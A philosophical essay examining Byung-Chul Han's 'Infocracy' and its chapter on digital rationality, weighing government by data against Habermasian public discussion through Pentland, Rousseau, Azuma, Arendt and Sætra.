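# Byung-Chul Han's argument against digital rationality and government by data

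## What does Han mean by communicative and digital rationality?

Byung-Chul Han is a philosopher and cultural critic who was born in Seoul in 1959 and moved to Germany in the 1980s. He writes in German and taught for some years at the Berlin University of the Arts. His books are short, plain and popular. Pibernat Vila (2024) calls him a mass literary phenomenon in *La engañosa idea de la infocracia*, a sceptical review. In October 2025 Han received Spain's Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities. Fanni notes in another review that the jury praised how directly he conveys new ideas.

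In *Infocracy*, an essay of about eighty pages in five chapters, Han argues that digitisation is eroding democracy. The German original appeared in 2021, and Daniel Steuer's English translation and a Spanish one, *Infocracia*, followed in 2022. Han begins with what he calls the information regime, in which power depends on access to information and on algorithms that process it. He then discusses election campaigns and public debate, why people no longer argue with one another, and, in the last chapter, the loss of belief in facts. The fourth chapter, "Digital Rationality", is only ten pages long and examines a proposal to let data decide instead of relying on public discussion. Han thinks this would end democracy. He contrasts the proposal with communicative rationality, an idea he takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026).

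### Communicative rationality

Communicative action is Habermas's term for speech in which people try to reach an understanding. Anyone who asserts something in such speech makes a validity claim, which is a claim that the assertion is true or right and can be defended with reasons. The hearer may accept the claim or contest it. If they contest it, the two argue, each giving reasons for or against the claim. Communicative rationality is the rationality of this exchange.

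Suppose a town council meets to decide whether to close a primary school. The education officer says that enrolment will fall to sixty within five years, and that it is unfair to make the other schools pay for half-empty classrooms. The first is a claim about facts and the second a claim about what is right, and the officer owes everyone present reasons for both. A mother objects that the forecast leaves out the ninety houses being built behind the station. Somebody then has to check, and the forecast may change. The mother may also learn what a new roof would cost, and ask for a bus instead of opposing the closure. A third person might doubt the officer's sincerity, having heard that a developer wants the site. Habermas's theory covers this too, because he holds that speakers refer to their own inner life as well as to facts and shared norms, and that others may dispute what they say about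 any of these.

The officer could have brought excellent figures and still not have been rational in this sense. Han quotes Habermas, who writes that a person who holds well-founded opinions and acts effectively is rational only by accident unless that person can also learn from mistakes, refuted hypotheses and failed interventions. People can improve statements that are open to criticism, so Habermas ties arguing to learning, and Han relies on this link when he discusses machines. Han also concludes from it that speakers must be prepared to be contradicted. He writes that an assertion without a question mark has nothing of discussion about it.

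Few council meetings go like this, and Habermas's critics have long complained that his theory describes a seminar, not politics. *Zu diesem Heft* (Czingon, 2019), an editorial in the German social science journal *Leviathan*, collects several of these complaints and adds Habermas's reply. Habermas means to describe what people have to assume, at least tacitly, before they will argue at all, not to measure real debates against an ideal. The mother at the meeting may well suspect that the council has already decided, but by standing up and giving a reason she treats the matter as one that a reason could change. So evidence that public debate is bad does not refute Habermas unless it shows that people have stopped making this assumption, which Han thinks is happening.

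### Why Han thinks discussion is failing

Han's diagnosis concerns the public sphere, the shared space in which citizens discuss matters that concern them all. Habermas made the concept famous in a 1962 book and later located the public sphere between civil society and the political system (Habermas, 2022). Han retells its history as a decline in which each new medium does further damage. Printed books created a reading public that was used to long chains of argument. His main example is an 1854 debate in which Stephen Douglas spoke for three hours, Abraham Lincoln had three hours to answer, and Douglas then spoke for another hour. Television turned this public into an audience that could not answer back. It still directed everyone's attention to the same matters, but digital media have no centre and do not. Han writes, "The public sphere disintegrates into private spaces" (English edition,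 quoted in Sánchez Lorda, 2026, *Between Critique and Determinism*).

Targeted political advertising is the clearest example of this mechanism. A campaign can send different, even contradictory, messages to different groups of voters, and nobody outside a group sees what its members received. In Habermas's terms, the campaign still makes validity claims, but the people most likely to contest them don't hear them. Han concludes that such advertising deprives society of its ability to observe itself.

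Han also argues that giving and weighing reasons is slow, while information is valuable only until something newer replaces it, which happens quickly. Emotion is faster than reasoning, so a false tweet can have more effect than a well-founded argument. He adds that there is more information than people can talk through. This last point matters most for what follows, because Han's opponents also start from it.

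Han says that the background speakers share is also shrinking. Habermas calls this background the lifeworld, meaning what people take for granted when they talk. At the council meeting, for example, they take for granted that children should go to school and that the council may decide where. Han holds that a lifeworld can stay intact only in a fairly homogeneous society, and that globalisation and digital networks are breaking it up. Some people respond by forming what he calls digital tribes, groups that use information to confirm who they are. For members, giving up an opinion would mean giving up an identity, so reasons don't persuade them.

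Han attributes the crisis mainly to people's lost capacity to listen to the Other, someone whose differing view could change their own. He also describes filter bubbles, the worlds of agreeable information that algorithms build around each user, and Sánchez Lorda reads him as blaming the crisis on them. But Han rejects the theory that they are the main cause. He writes that personalised feeds play only a minimal part and that people indoctrinate themselves offline as well. Members of digital tribes do encounter facts that contradict their beliefs, but they ignore those facts. If Han is right, a better-designed feed would not repair the public sphere.

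The evidence for all this is thin. We can learn little from one celebrated debate in 1854 about how most citizens of the time argued, or how many of them had any say. Sánchez Lorda objects that Han offers theoretical arguments and no data, and points to the sociologist Manuel Castells, who documented how protesters in the Arab Spring, Occupy Wall Street and the Spanish Indignados movement used the internet to organise against established power. Those cases count against Han's flat claim that digital communities cannot act politically, though they don't show that people reason well together online.

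Han's best support comes from Habermas himself, in an interview that Claudia Czingon, Aletta Diefenbach and Victor Kempf conducted to mark his ninetieth birthday. They put their questions to him in writing in October 2019, according to the Polish translation, *Uniwersalizm moralny w czasach politycznego regresu* (Habermas, Czingon and colleagues, 2020). *Leviathan* printed the interview in 2020, and an English version, *Moral Universalism at a Time of Political Regression*, appeared the same year. In the passage Han quotes, Habermas says he does not know what in the digital world could replace the large political public spheres that developed from the eighteenth century onwards and are now close to collapse. He asks how a decentralised network could sustain a public sphere in which communication circulates among the whole population.

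Habermas does admit here that he doesn't know what comes next, and Han is entitled to use that admission. But Habermas doesn't say in it that discussion is obsolete, and earlier in the same interview he disagrees with the kind of story Han tells. He says he does not underrate the new media, but thinks it too early to treat the user who hunts for likes and followers as typical of society as a whole. He finds a picture of cultural conflict incomplete if it leaves out rising inequality and deregulated world markets. He also does not share the view that a common world needs a homogeneous population. He argues that as a population becomes more diverse, what holds it together shifts from inherited custom to the role of citizen, in which people recognise one another as holders of equal rights and joint authors of the law. Han's pessimism therefore goes well beyond anything he could have got from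 Habermas, and the part about homogeneity looks to me like the weakest step in it.

### Digital rationality as the substitute

Habermas asked what could take over the work of the public sphere. In Han's account, dataists answer that data and artificial intelligence can. Han calls someone a dataist if they believe that enough data and computation can explain and steer society. In his first chapter, he introduces dataism as the ambition to calculate everything that is and will be. He finds something totalitarian in the dataists' wish for total knowledge, though unlike the totalitarian movements of the last century, they offer no grand story about history and look for no deeper reality behind the data.

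In the fourth chapter, he describes how such a person would see the council meeting. They would consider discussion a slow and inefficient way to process information. In this view, the officer and the mother disagree because each has processed too little information, and neither could process enough because finite human understanding can't take in unlimited data. Talking things over worked when people could survey the relevant information, but now there is too much of it. A system with access to data on births, building permits, bus routes and household budgets could find an arrangement that leaves everyone better off and that the people in the room would never have reached by themselves.

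Han calls this way of reaching decisions digital rationality and defines it as a form of rationality that does without communication and discussion. It replaces each part of Habermas's account. Algorithms replace arguments, though Han denies that computing amounts to reasoning, and machine learning, in which a program corrects its own errors, replaces what people learn by being contradicted. Even Habermas's requirement that the whole population take part has a counterpart, since the data come from everyone, including the parents who never go to meetings. But these parents take part by leaving traces of what they do, and a trace is not a validity claim. It records that a family drives to the next town each morning, but not whether the family thinks it should have to.

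Sabău (2025), in *Infocracy. The End of Democracy?*, defines digital rationality much more broadly, as all the techniques and procedures that information technology has established. By that definition, every spreadsheet would be a case of digital rationality, and the contrast with Habermas would be weaker. Han's own definition is narrower and more useful. A council that commissions a computer forecast and then argues about it is still engaged in communicative action, because somebody has to defend the forecast like any other claim in the debate. The council moves to digital rationality when it lets the forecast settle the question and nobody has to answer the mother anymore.

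### Two meanings of "infocracy"

Han uses the word "infocracy" for two different conditions. In the second chapter, it means the present state of democracy, degraded by floods of information and marked by troll armies, bots, memes, false news and campaigns run as information wars. The publisher's description of *Infocracy* covers only this meaning. In the fourth chapter, it means a possible future, which Han also calls a "digital postdemocracy", in which rule by data replaces democracy altogether. In this future, experts and computer scientists take over from politicians, parties lose their purpose, and political discussion continues but is secondary.

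These two conditions are nearly opposites. Today's infocracy is loud, emotional and full of conflict, while the future one would be quiet and run by administrators who pride themselves on having no ideology. Han moves between them without telling the reader, and because he describes both as based on data, the change is easy to miss. He does connect them, since the dataists' chief reason for wanting to do without public debate is that it has broken down. But evidence for his account of the troll armies is not evidence that anything like government by algorithm is on its way, so a reader can accept the account and still doubt the prediction.

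### Who is speaking in the chapter

In much of "Digital Rationality," Han speaks for the dataists rather than for himself. He often uses the conditional, writing that they would claim artificial intelligence listens better than people do, and would argue that parties make sense only in a society with deep inequalities or class divisions. He then drops the conditional and continues their case in plain statements about what will happen, including the forecast of a digital postdemocracy. Sánchez Lorda, who quotes the forecast at length, rightly attributes it to the dataists, but anyone who read the passage alone would take it for Han's own prediction. The Spanish translation makes the attribution easier to see than the English does. In the Spanish, more data and better algorithms only promise to optimize the social system, while in the English they are "what will allow us to optimize the social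 system."

Han's replies take up little of the ten pages. He says that the dataists' picture of human beings, which reduces them to predictable behaviour, is hard to reconcile with democratic principles, and that replacing the public sphere with data analysis would end democracy. He hardly argues for either claim there. Most of his reasons are in the previous chapter, "The End of Communicative Action", where he explains what people gain from listening to someone who disagrees with them. Read alone, the fourth chapter contains a fluent case for dataism and little against it.

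The conditional verbs also make it unclear whom Han is arguing against. Sánchez Lorda complains that Han never specifies who the dataists are. That is a little unfair, because Han names one, the American computer scientist Alex Pentland. He also quotes the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma in support of the dataist case and calls Jean-Jacques Rousseau the first dataist. But the doctrine in the chapter combines quotations with what Han supposes dataists would say, and quite possibly none of the three held all of it.

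## Who proposes to replace discussion with data?

The postdemocracy that Han's dataists forecast depends on people at every level of a society broadly accepting how their society works. Nobody then needs politics in the strong sense, which for Han means action that creates a new state of society. As conflicts of class and interest fade, parties grow alike and only upkeep remains. Han calls this "data-driven systems management" in the English edition, which Sánchez Lorda quotes.

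The first half of this argument hardly involves data, because the premise that a society has no serious conflicts left already makes most of the case against parties. None of the chapter's thirteen endnotes is attached to this passage, so one has to look at the people Han cites elsewhere in the chapter to find out whether anybody holds the doctrine.

### Alex Pentland's data-driven society

Han calls Pentland, who works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a staunch dataist. In *Social Physics* (2014), Pentland looks for mathematical regularities in how ideas pass from person to person and change what people do. He uses records of phone calls, purchases and movements, which he calls digital bread crumbs. He trusts these more than anything people post about themselves, because people edit what they post. His team also hung badges with sensors around people's necks. Lee Rainie's 2015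 review in Issues in Science and Technology, *A New Social Science*, explains that these "sociometers" tracked the wearers' movements, recorded their voices and timed their encounters with one another. Han quotes Pentland's hope that enough data of this kind could let us see society as if with a God's eye, understand how it works and solve its problems.

The experiments were more modest. Managers at a Bank of America call centre had staggered coffee breaks so that only one person rested at a time. Pentland persuaded the manager to let people take their breaks together, expecting them to talk more and work better. In his October 2013 Scientific American article, *How Big Data Can Transform Society for the Better*, he puts the gain at $15 million a year. He is more careful in his book, where, according to the extracts in service-science.info's *Social Physics*, the manager changed the breaks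 at all the company's call centres and forecast a gain of that size.

Pentland used the data to get people talking, which fits poorly with Han's definition of digital rationality as doing without communication. Pentland also reports that groups scored higher on collective intelligence when their members took turns more evenly in conversation, and that e-mail never fully replaces meetings. In a later essay for BBVA OpenMind, he writes that a society's norms come from communication between peers, not from markets or individuals.

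However, the badges record only who talks to whom, for how long and in what tone, not whether anyone gave a good reason. At the council meeting, a badge would log the mother's objection as one turn of twenty seconds, and the log would be the same if nobody were building the ninety houses. This doesn't trouble Pentland, because he found that the pattern of idea flow mattered more to a group's performance than all other factors combined. So Han is right that Pentland's account has no place for a person who makes a validity claim and defends it, though he is wrong if he means that Pentland wants people to talk less.

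For his other main example, Han quotes Pentland's warning that hundreds of millions of people could die in the next flu pandemic although the means to contain it now exist. Pentland says the main obstacles are worries about privacy and the lack of any consensus on how to balance personal and social values. He had already described how the containment would work in *Reinventing Society in the Wake of Big Data* (Pentland, 2012). People who are falling ill change their routines, so someone who watched everyone's behaviour in real time could follow the infection from one person to the next. "And if you can see it, you can stop it," he said. This overlooks that somebody would still have to decide whom to isolate or which schools to close, and defend the decision.

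Han leaves out Pentland's own answer to the privacy problem. Since 2007 Pentland had argued for what he came to call a "New Deal on Data". It would give people three rights, modelled on English common law: to possess the data about them, to control how others use it, and to have it destroyed or passed on. Companies would have to explain their terms in plain language and get people to opt in. Rainie adds that Pentland wanted these rights backed by contracts with enforceable penalties.

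Pentland's motive was partly practical, since companies keep data to themselves and he expected people who controlled their own data to share it willingly. He doesn't explain what would happen to the flu map if a third of the population refused to share theirs. He also concedes in *Social Physics* that his reforms would do little to protect citizens against the government, which is the case Han cares about most.

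Pentland does not propose to abolish parties, parliaments or elections in any of these writings. He complains that political institutions are deadlocked and wants to use data to design governments that work better. In 2012 he said that people had to debate now whom a data-driven society should serve, which he described as a question of values and ethics. He also warned that somebody could use the same data to build a world worse than anything George Orwell imagined. In *Data-driven societies* (Pentland, 2013), he asked for field tests, respect for individual dignity, and full accountability.

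Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of what she calls surveillance capitalism, reads Pentland more harshly, and Han quotes her against the dataists. A New Statesman article about her book repeats her view that Pentland expects computational governance to replace politics. It quotes him as writing that we "can no longer think of ourselves as only individuals" who take carefully considered decisions. Because he wrote "only", Pentland is denying that individual deliberation is all there is, which is a much weaker claim than that we should do without it.

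Zuboff and Han still have reason to worry about Pentland. In an experiment with 2.7 million small investors on the trading network eToro, his team gave some of them discount coupons to get them to look at a wider range of other traders' ideas. Profits across the network rose by more than 6 per cent. But the researchers, not the traders, had decided what a healthy flow of ideas was. A government with such a tool could steer what people think without abolishing parliament.

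### Rousseau's sum of differences

Han finds an older source for the programme in *The Social Contract* (1762). In Book II, chapter 3, Rousseau distinguishes the general will, which is what a people wills in its common interest, from the will of all, which is only the sum of private wishes. He writes that if the pluses and minuses that cancel one another are taken away from the private wills, the general will remains as the sum of the differences. He adds that if a well-informed people decided without its citizens communicating with one another, the many small differences would always produce the general will.

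Rousseau gives no formula, but one can work out a simple version. Suppose five citizens want to change the town's bus budget by +30, +10, 0, −10 and −20 thousand euros. After the increases and cuts cancel, +10 remains, an average of +2 per citizen. Azuma takes Rousseau's mathematics literally. Teraoka (2017) explains in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility* that Azuma compares the will of all to scalars, which have only a size, and the general will to vectors, which also have a direction. The changes the five citizens want add up to 70 thousand euros if only size counts, but to a net increase of just 10 thousand if direction counts too.

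Suppose the five talk before they decide, and hear that the hospital's cleaners depend on the first bus of the morning. The citizen at −10 moves to +10, the one at −20 moves to 0, and the average rises to +10. Han restates Rousseau in the dataists' terms: the more varied the data collected, the more authentic the general will, and discussion distorts the result. On that view, the true result was the average of +2 from before the discussion.

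For Habermas, whether +10 is a better answer than +2 depends on why the two citizens changed their wishes. It is better if the cleaners persuaded them, because the town has then learned something, but worse if they changed because their employer was sitting across the table. The five numbers are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them could distinguish the two. Somebody also has to choose the calculation. Before the discussion, the average wish was +2 but the median was 0.

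Readers of Rousseau disagree about whether he meant to bar all discussion or only factions. Han takes the first view and writes that Rousseau explicitly excluded communication. According to Teraoka, Azuma makes the slightly weaker claim that Rousseau denied that citizens need to exchange opinions.

The other reading relies on the lines that follow, where Rousseau turns to factions. Suppose the citizens at 0, −10 and −20 form a ratepayers' league and all three declare for −20. The average drops to −4, and five different opinions become three. Rousseau complains that associations make the differences fewer and the result less general, until one group outweighs all the others and its particular opinion rules. The damage here comes from two people giving up their own judgement for a common line, which a citizen who changes her mind after hearing about the cleaners has not done.

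Han's "explicitly" is too strong, because Rousseau's text allows both readings. Rousseau says the general will always emerges when citizens are silent, which doesn't mean it never emerges after they talk. In Book IV he treats long debates as a sign that private interests are prevailing. Yet in the same book he mentions the citizens' right to speak, propose and discuss, and remarks drily that governments take great care to keep it for their own members.

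A bigger problem with his description of Rousseau as the first dataist is that Rousseau's citizens vote. When a law is proposed, each citizen knowingly answers whether it agrees with the general will. Their answers aren't inferred from data about their behavior, such as where they get on the bus.

### Hiroki Azuma's limits on debate

"Digital Rationality" opens with a long quotation about information overload from Azuma's *General Will 2.0*, which appeared in English in 2014. Azuma concludes that citizens can no longer assume they share enough to begin a discussion, and that the public sphere Habermas and the philosopher Hannah Arendt hold up as an ideal does not exist. Han introduces the passage as what dataists believe and names Azuma only in an endnote.

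Azuma does not want to get rid of deliberation, as Teraoka stresses, although his remedy at first sounds like that of Han's dataist. Google and similar services store what people search for and want, including much that those people have forgotten. Azuma regards this database as an updated general will, or more precisely a general desire, and speaks of a "politics without communication" that could draw on it. In his model, a society can understand itself through both the state and the database, and he expects the two to conflict. People would still deliberate, but within limits set by everyone else's recorded desires.

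His prototype is the Japanese video site Niconico, where many users' comments create a mood that any speaker has to take into account. In the case of the school closure, the councillors might argue in front of a screen showing how the town feels, which they could not ignore.

Teraoka defends the idea because it would include people whom public discussion leaves out. Discussion favours people with education, knowledge of the subject and an interest in politics. Others stay away, and Teraoka suggests that society may have made them indifferent, in which case it is unfair to ignore them. The database would take account of what they want even though they never set out to contribute.

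This defence is ambiguous, because Teraoka calls the database both a supplement to deliberation and a limiting condition on it. Councillors can weigh a supplement and then reject it, but a limit would bind them and give great power to whoever interprets the data. Even so, Azuma's proposal retains debate, and Han omits that proposal when he uses Azuma's diagnosis to describe the dataists.

### Han's own case for digital rationality

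Han himself came closer than any other writer to the dataist position he describes. In 2013 he published a short essay, *Digitale Rationalität und das Ende des kommunikativen Handelns* ("Digital Rationality and the End of Communicative Action"), whose title he later split between two chapters of *Infocracy* (2021). De Simone (2016) quotes long passages from the essay in a review of the Italian translation, and much of what Han attributes to the dataists in *Infocracy* appears there in his own voice.

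In the essay, Han holds that the end of ideologies leads inevitably to the end of political parties. His example is Beppe Grillo, the Italian comedian whose movement claimed to be neither left nor right, and he asks whether a representative democracy without parties is conceivable. As in *Infocracy*, he reads Rousseau as a thinker who wanted citizens to decide without communicating, but here he uses him to support his own case. He jokes that today Rousseau might have become a *hikikomori*, the Japanese word for someone who withdraws from society and shuts himself in with a computer. Han argues that because the internet can't sustain discussion, we should look for alternatives to the public sphere rather than an equivalent of it. He asks whether the web lets us conceive of a new rationality that comes before discussion and might bring more justice and democracy than the communicative kind.

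Han's reason for replacing discussion with data was inclusion. People who can't go to a public space and debate have no part in decisions made through discussion. Digital rationality could include everyone who leaves traces on the internet, even the *hikikomori*. Han thought the result might be more direct than direct democracy.

This argument from 2013 is better than any Han gives the dataists in *Infocracy* (2021), which reduces the point about inclusion to one sentence. Han doesn't take up his earlier argument there, though he could have answered it, for example by pointing out that digital rationality also excludes people, since those who are not online leave no traces.

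It is hard to know how seriously Han meant the essay. The philosopher Federica Giardini, in an afterword to the Italian edition, calls it a provocative pamphlet, and Han phrased many of its boldest ideas as questions. But De Simone reports that Han called for a shift from "discursive idealism" to "digital materialism", and in one passage Han states outright that the move from public assembly to private accumulation produces a new form of democracy.

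The two texts differ most clearly on who uses the data. In 2013 Han writes that big data records wishes and fears people are not aware of, that it gives access to their unconscious, and that analysts will soon be able to relate these hidden desires to political decisions. In the first chapter of *Infocracy* he returns to this idea, which he calls the "digital unconscious", but draws the opposite lesson, that the data allow those in power to influence people without their being aware of it. Han's *Psychopolitics*, published between the two, is subtitled *Neoliberalism and New Technologies of Power*, so the change began well before 2021.

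In "Digital Rationality", Han does not explain why he changed his mind. Neither the chapter nor its notes mention the earlier essay, so someone who reads only *Infocracy* will not learn that Han once argued for much of what he now attributes to unnamed dataists. He has not gone back to his earlier hopes. In October 2025, accepting the Princess of Asturias Award in Oviedo, he said that the urgent task of politics was to control and regulate technological development instead of merely keeping up with it.

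## Why does Han think that government by data would end politics?

By 2021 Han believed that the substitution he had once recommended would end politics. He never lists his reasons. Some are single sentences in "Digital Rationality", some are in the chapter before it, and some appear only in his quotations from other people. Together they make four arguments, some much better than others, about machine reasoning, individual freedom, the goals of a society, and the people who disagree with us.

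### Algorithms in place of arguments

For Habermas, people who reason also learn from criticism. Han thinks artificial intelligence only computes. A program corrects its errors without anyone having to persuade it, so in his view an algorithm merely imitates an argument. If a town lets an algorithm decide about its school, the decision has no reasons behind it for the townspeople to examine, and it isn't rational in Habermas's sense, however well it turns out.

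In 2021 this was a fair description of programs that ranked posts or forecast sales, but AI now produces arguments too. An OpenAI system has proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A proof is an argument whose steps any reader may challenge, and a committee of five experts challenged this one. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

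Machine arguments can also contain ordinary mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, looks at 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45 per cent came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

Han could reply that the system still only computes. Feige (2025) defends a similar view in *Kritik der Digitalisierung*, arguing that language models do not know what they are talking about, and that acting means seeing something as good and bringing it about, which only a living being can do. Feige may be right about minds, but Habermas calls a statement rational when others can criticise it and its author can improve it. The Yang–Mills proof meets that standard regardless of what happened inside the machine.

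A different claim still holds, that anyone who makes a validity claim must also answer for it. A machine could add the missing references to the proof, but OpenAI was responsible for supplying them. Suppose a system recommends closing the school, gives better reasons than the education officer and answers every objection. It still pays no local tax, has no child at the school and has no council seat to lose if the ninety new houses fill up with families. A consultant from another town is in much the same position, and the council can listen to one without difficulty, but letting the consultant decide is a problem. Han underrates what machines can do, but arguing well does not give an adviser the right to decide for the people who must live with the result.

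### Prediction and the free individual

Discussion makes sense only among people who can accept or refuse a reason. According to Han, dataists start from the collective and regard the autonomous individual as a fiction. They believe they can predict behaviour precisely and control it, and that total knowledge therefore makes individual freedom obsolete. A government that believed this would have no use for reasons, because it could condition people instead.

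Han quotes two authors to show that people think this way. The first, named only in an endnote, is the American behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained conduct by its causes in the environment. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), Skinner calls autonomous man a device for explaining what we could not otherwise explain. He says we built this figure out of ignorance, and that it dissolves as our knowledge grows. The second is Pentland, who wrote in *New Scientist* in 2014 that we should drop the fiction of the individual as the basic unit of rationality, because the social fabric around us largely determines how rational we are. Han also cites Pentland's remark in *Social Physics* that almost all everyday actions are habits learned from watching others, so we can observe people as we observe apes or bees.

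Skinner denies that there is an inner person who decides, whereas Pentland thinks that people reason well or badly depending on the company they keep. Habermas could accept Pentland's view, since he too finds rationality in what happens between people. But Pentland thinks people mostly pass on examples and habits to one another, while Habermas thinks they pass on reasons.

People can predict behaviour without agreeing with Skinner. A neighbour who knows the mother well could have predicted that she would object to the closure and that a bus would satisfy her. The neighbour would have been right because the mother responds to reasons. If nobody could foresee what she would do, she would seem erratic rather than freer. Many philosophers hold that an action can be both caused and free. Others reply that if earlier causes fixed her objection, she could not have done otherwise. This debate is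 centuries older than big data, and a program can forecast how many people will take the bus without settling it.

Han's argument about control is stronger. A council that foresees the mother's objection can prepare a better answer. It can also find out that she sings in a choir on Thursdays and hold the meeting on a Thursday to keep her away. Both responses use the same forecast, but the second treats her objection as an event to prevent. In another passage that Han quotes, Pentland expected that within a few years we would probably have continuous data on the behaviour of nearly all humanity, and hoped that we could then better understand and control our society. He does not say whether by control he means answering objections better or preventing them.

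Skinner wrote a book to convince readers that nobody autonomously weighs reasons, yet he relied on those readers to weigh his. This old objection, which Han doesn't use, is awkward for Skinner, but it doesn't show that conditioning would fail. Han turns instead to Zuboff, who calls for indignation that people are losing the expectation of being masters of their own lives. He then imagines the dataists hearing her as a ghostly voice from a past age. The chapter ends with Michel Foucault's image of man as a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, which Han changes to a sea of data. This ending is a lament, and it gives nobody who agrees with Skinner a reason to change their mind.

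### A society with nothing to dispute

Han also says that dataists see society as an organism that differs from others only in being more complex. Organs make no validity claims and do not dispute how blood is shared among them. In a society like this, only the efficient exchange of information between the parts counts. Nobody could contest the society's goal, and planning, control and conditioning replace politics. Feige similarly complains that what critical theorists call instrumental reason can be used to judge how efficient something is, but not whether it is desirable.

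But somebody has to choose what a program optimises. Suppose closing the school saves the town €200,000 a year and adds 25 minutes a day to each of sixty pupils' journeys. Over 190 school days, the pupils lose 4,750 hours. If the program counts an hour of a child's time as €30, the lost time costs €142,500 and the school closes, but at €50 an hour it costs €237,500 and the school stays open.

Complete data on every family in the town would not contain the right price. A dataist might estimate it from what parents already pay to save their children time, but rich parents can pay more for the same half hour than poor ones, so whoever adopts that estimate has decided whose time counts for more. The Yang–Mills committee faced a mild version of this problem. Douglas and colleagues write that a computer could determine whether the formal proof was valid, but the hard question was whether the theorem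 proved was the one announced. For the town, the equivalent question is whether the program has optimised what people meant by a good school system.

So politics would continue in Han's organism, but it would pass to whoever sets the price. If the council sets it in public, the town can go on arguing about it. Han's warning applies when a programmer sets it, because the programmer then makes a political decision without anyone noticing.

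Han's argument does not apply to every automated decision. In *El gobierno de los algoritmos*, the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2025) points out that once a political community becomes complex enough, it needs to standardise and automate some of its collective decisions. He adds that people invented such procedures to reduce human intervention. An official who calculates pensions by a formula has a harder time favouring a cousin. A town can stop debating each pension without turning into an organism, provided that its citizens can reopen debate about the formula. The doctrine Han describes rules out that debate, but a government can automate a great deal without holding the doctrine.

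### The Other, and what data leave out

The argument Han cares about most comes partly from Hannah Arendt. In the passages he quotes, she calls political thinking representative, meaning that people form an opinion by considering a matter from several points of view and imagining the standpoints of those who are absent. A councillor thinking about the closure might ask how it would look to her if she worked nights and had no car. She would be thinking for herself from another person's position, and wouldn't have to adopt a night worker's opinion or count how many people share it. Han combines this with Habermas's requirement that others be able to contest what a speaker says, and concludes that an opinion formed without the Other is merely dogmatic.

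Data about a night worker might show when he leaves home and what he buys, but a system would have to infer his objection to the closure. Innerarity rejects that inference in an interview, UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*. He criticises a "democracy of recommendations", in which politics would use the methods Amazon uses to suggest products. He says it replaces people's explicit will with the implicit will of the consumer, even though what people want depends on what they say they want.

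Yet the night worker does not speak in Arendt's account either. The councillor only imagines him, and she may get him wrong or never think of him. She could correct this with records showing that forty parents in the town work nights, and in 2013 Han hoped that data would bring in people who never come to meetings. Han treats Arendt's and Habermas's accounts as one here, although an imagined objector cannot interrupt the councillor. His argument works better if it rests on Habermas alone. The night worker must be able to turn up, or write in, and say that both the councillor's picture of him and the database's are wrong. His protest would be pointless under government by data, but not under a council that used data to find out whom it had forgotten.

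Han thinks the Other has disappeared because society has become atomised and narcissistic. Everyone is busy displaying themselves, and people have lost their empathy and with it the ability to listen. He gives the personalisation of the internet only a minimal part in this. The American activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble", instead blames the algorithms that do the personalising. In the passage Han quotes, Pariser describes prediction machines that keep refining a theory of who each user is and what the user will want next. Pariser fears for democracy because it depends on people caring about matters beyond their immediate interests.

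Picchione (2023), in *Byung-Chul Han*, traces this theme to *The Agony of Eros*, where Han argues that self-absorbed people cannot bear anyone who resists being consumed. Han thinks social media make this worse by abolishing the distance that lets another person remain other. Picchione finds the evidence for narcissism overwhelming, but doubts Han's earlier claim that a globalised society sees migrants as a burden more than a threat. He takes right-wing immigration policies in rich countries to suggest that people still fear the Other.

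*Infocracy* partly answers this objection, because the digital tribes it describes treat outsiders as enemies. But Han must then explain how people who worship themselves come to submit to a tribe, and he offers no data to show that either self-worship or tribalism matters more than the algorithms Pariser blames.

If Han is right about the causes, government by data would complete a loss that had already begun for other reasons. A dataist could reply that people who have already stopped listening to one another lose nothing when debate ends. Han would have to answer that people can learn to listen again only where they still have to face one another's objections, and that a town that closes its council chamber loses one of the few places to practise. He doesn't make this argument, and without it his diagnosis gives people little reason to defend institutions that he describes as nearly hollow.

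### Sætra's magical decision box

Han does not present the dataists' case at length. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) makes a more careful case than Han gives them. His first premise is that we should judge policies by a society's fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. The second is that we should carry out the policies that come out best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, including complex social and economic questions. Sætra assumes this third premise for the sake of argument and says that the case fails without it.

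Sætra then asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, it has clearly outperformed human experts and made no major errors. Sætra would use it even though nobody can work out how it reasons.

He considers five objections. The first two are that people need politics to flourish and that a government in which they take no part lacks legitimacy. He replies that few citizens make policy now, and that more might join in if politics dealt only with basic values. The third is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing, but he replies that this would rule out even brake assistance in cars. The fourth, that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, doesn't trouble him much, since politicians don't follow their economists' reasoning either and can judge a tax system by its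 results. The fifth is that it is unclear who would be accountable when things go wrong, and he suggests a human oversight council or the companies that built the system.

Sætra requires that citizens set the goals democratically and that people be able to step in when the system fails, as many programs trained on normal behaviour did during the Covid-19 pandemic. He also admits that a real box would have makers, most of them seeking profit, and that putting it in power would in a sense put its makers in power.

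By setting these conditions, he accepts much of what Han says about goals. People would still discuss what their society is for, so he is hardly a dataist by Han's definition. He calls his defence shallow partly because it sets aside some of Han's other worries, including the loss of freedom and the reduction of people to data for behaviourist control.

The weak point is Sætra's division of labour, in which citizens choose the values and the machine chooses the means. He gives the example of traffic lights that keep cars moving while minimising casualties. Nearly everyone wants both, but people start to disagree when a faster junction means one more broken leg a year, and they can't settle whether that is worth it by consulting a list of values. The mother at the council meeting found out what she wanted by arguing about the means. She came to save the school, but asked for a bus once she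 had heard what a new roof would cost.

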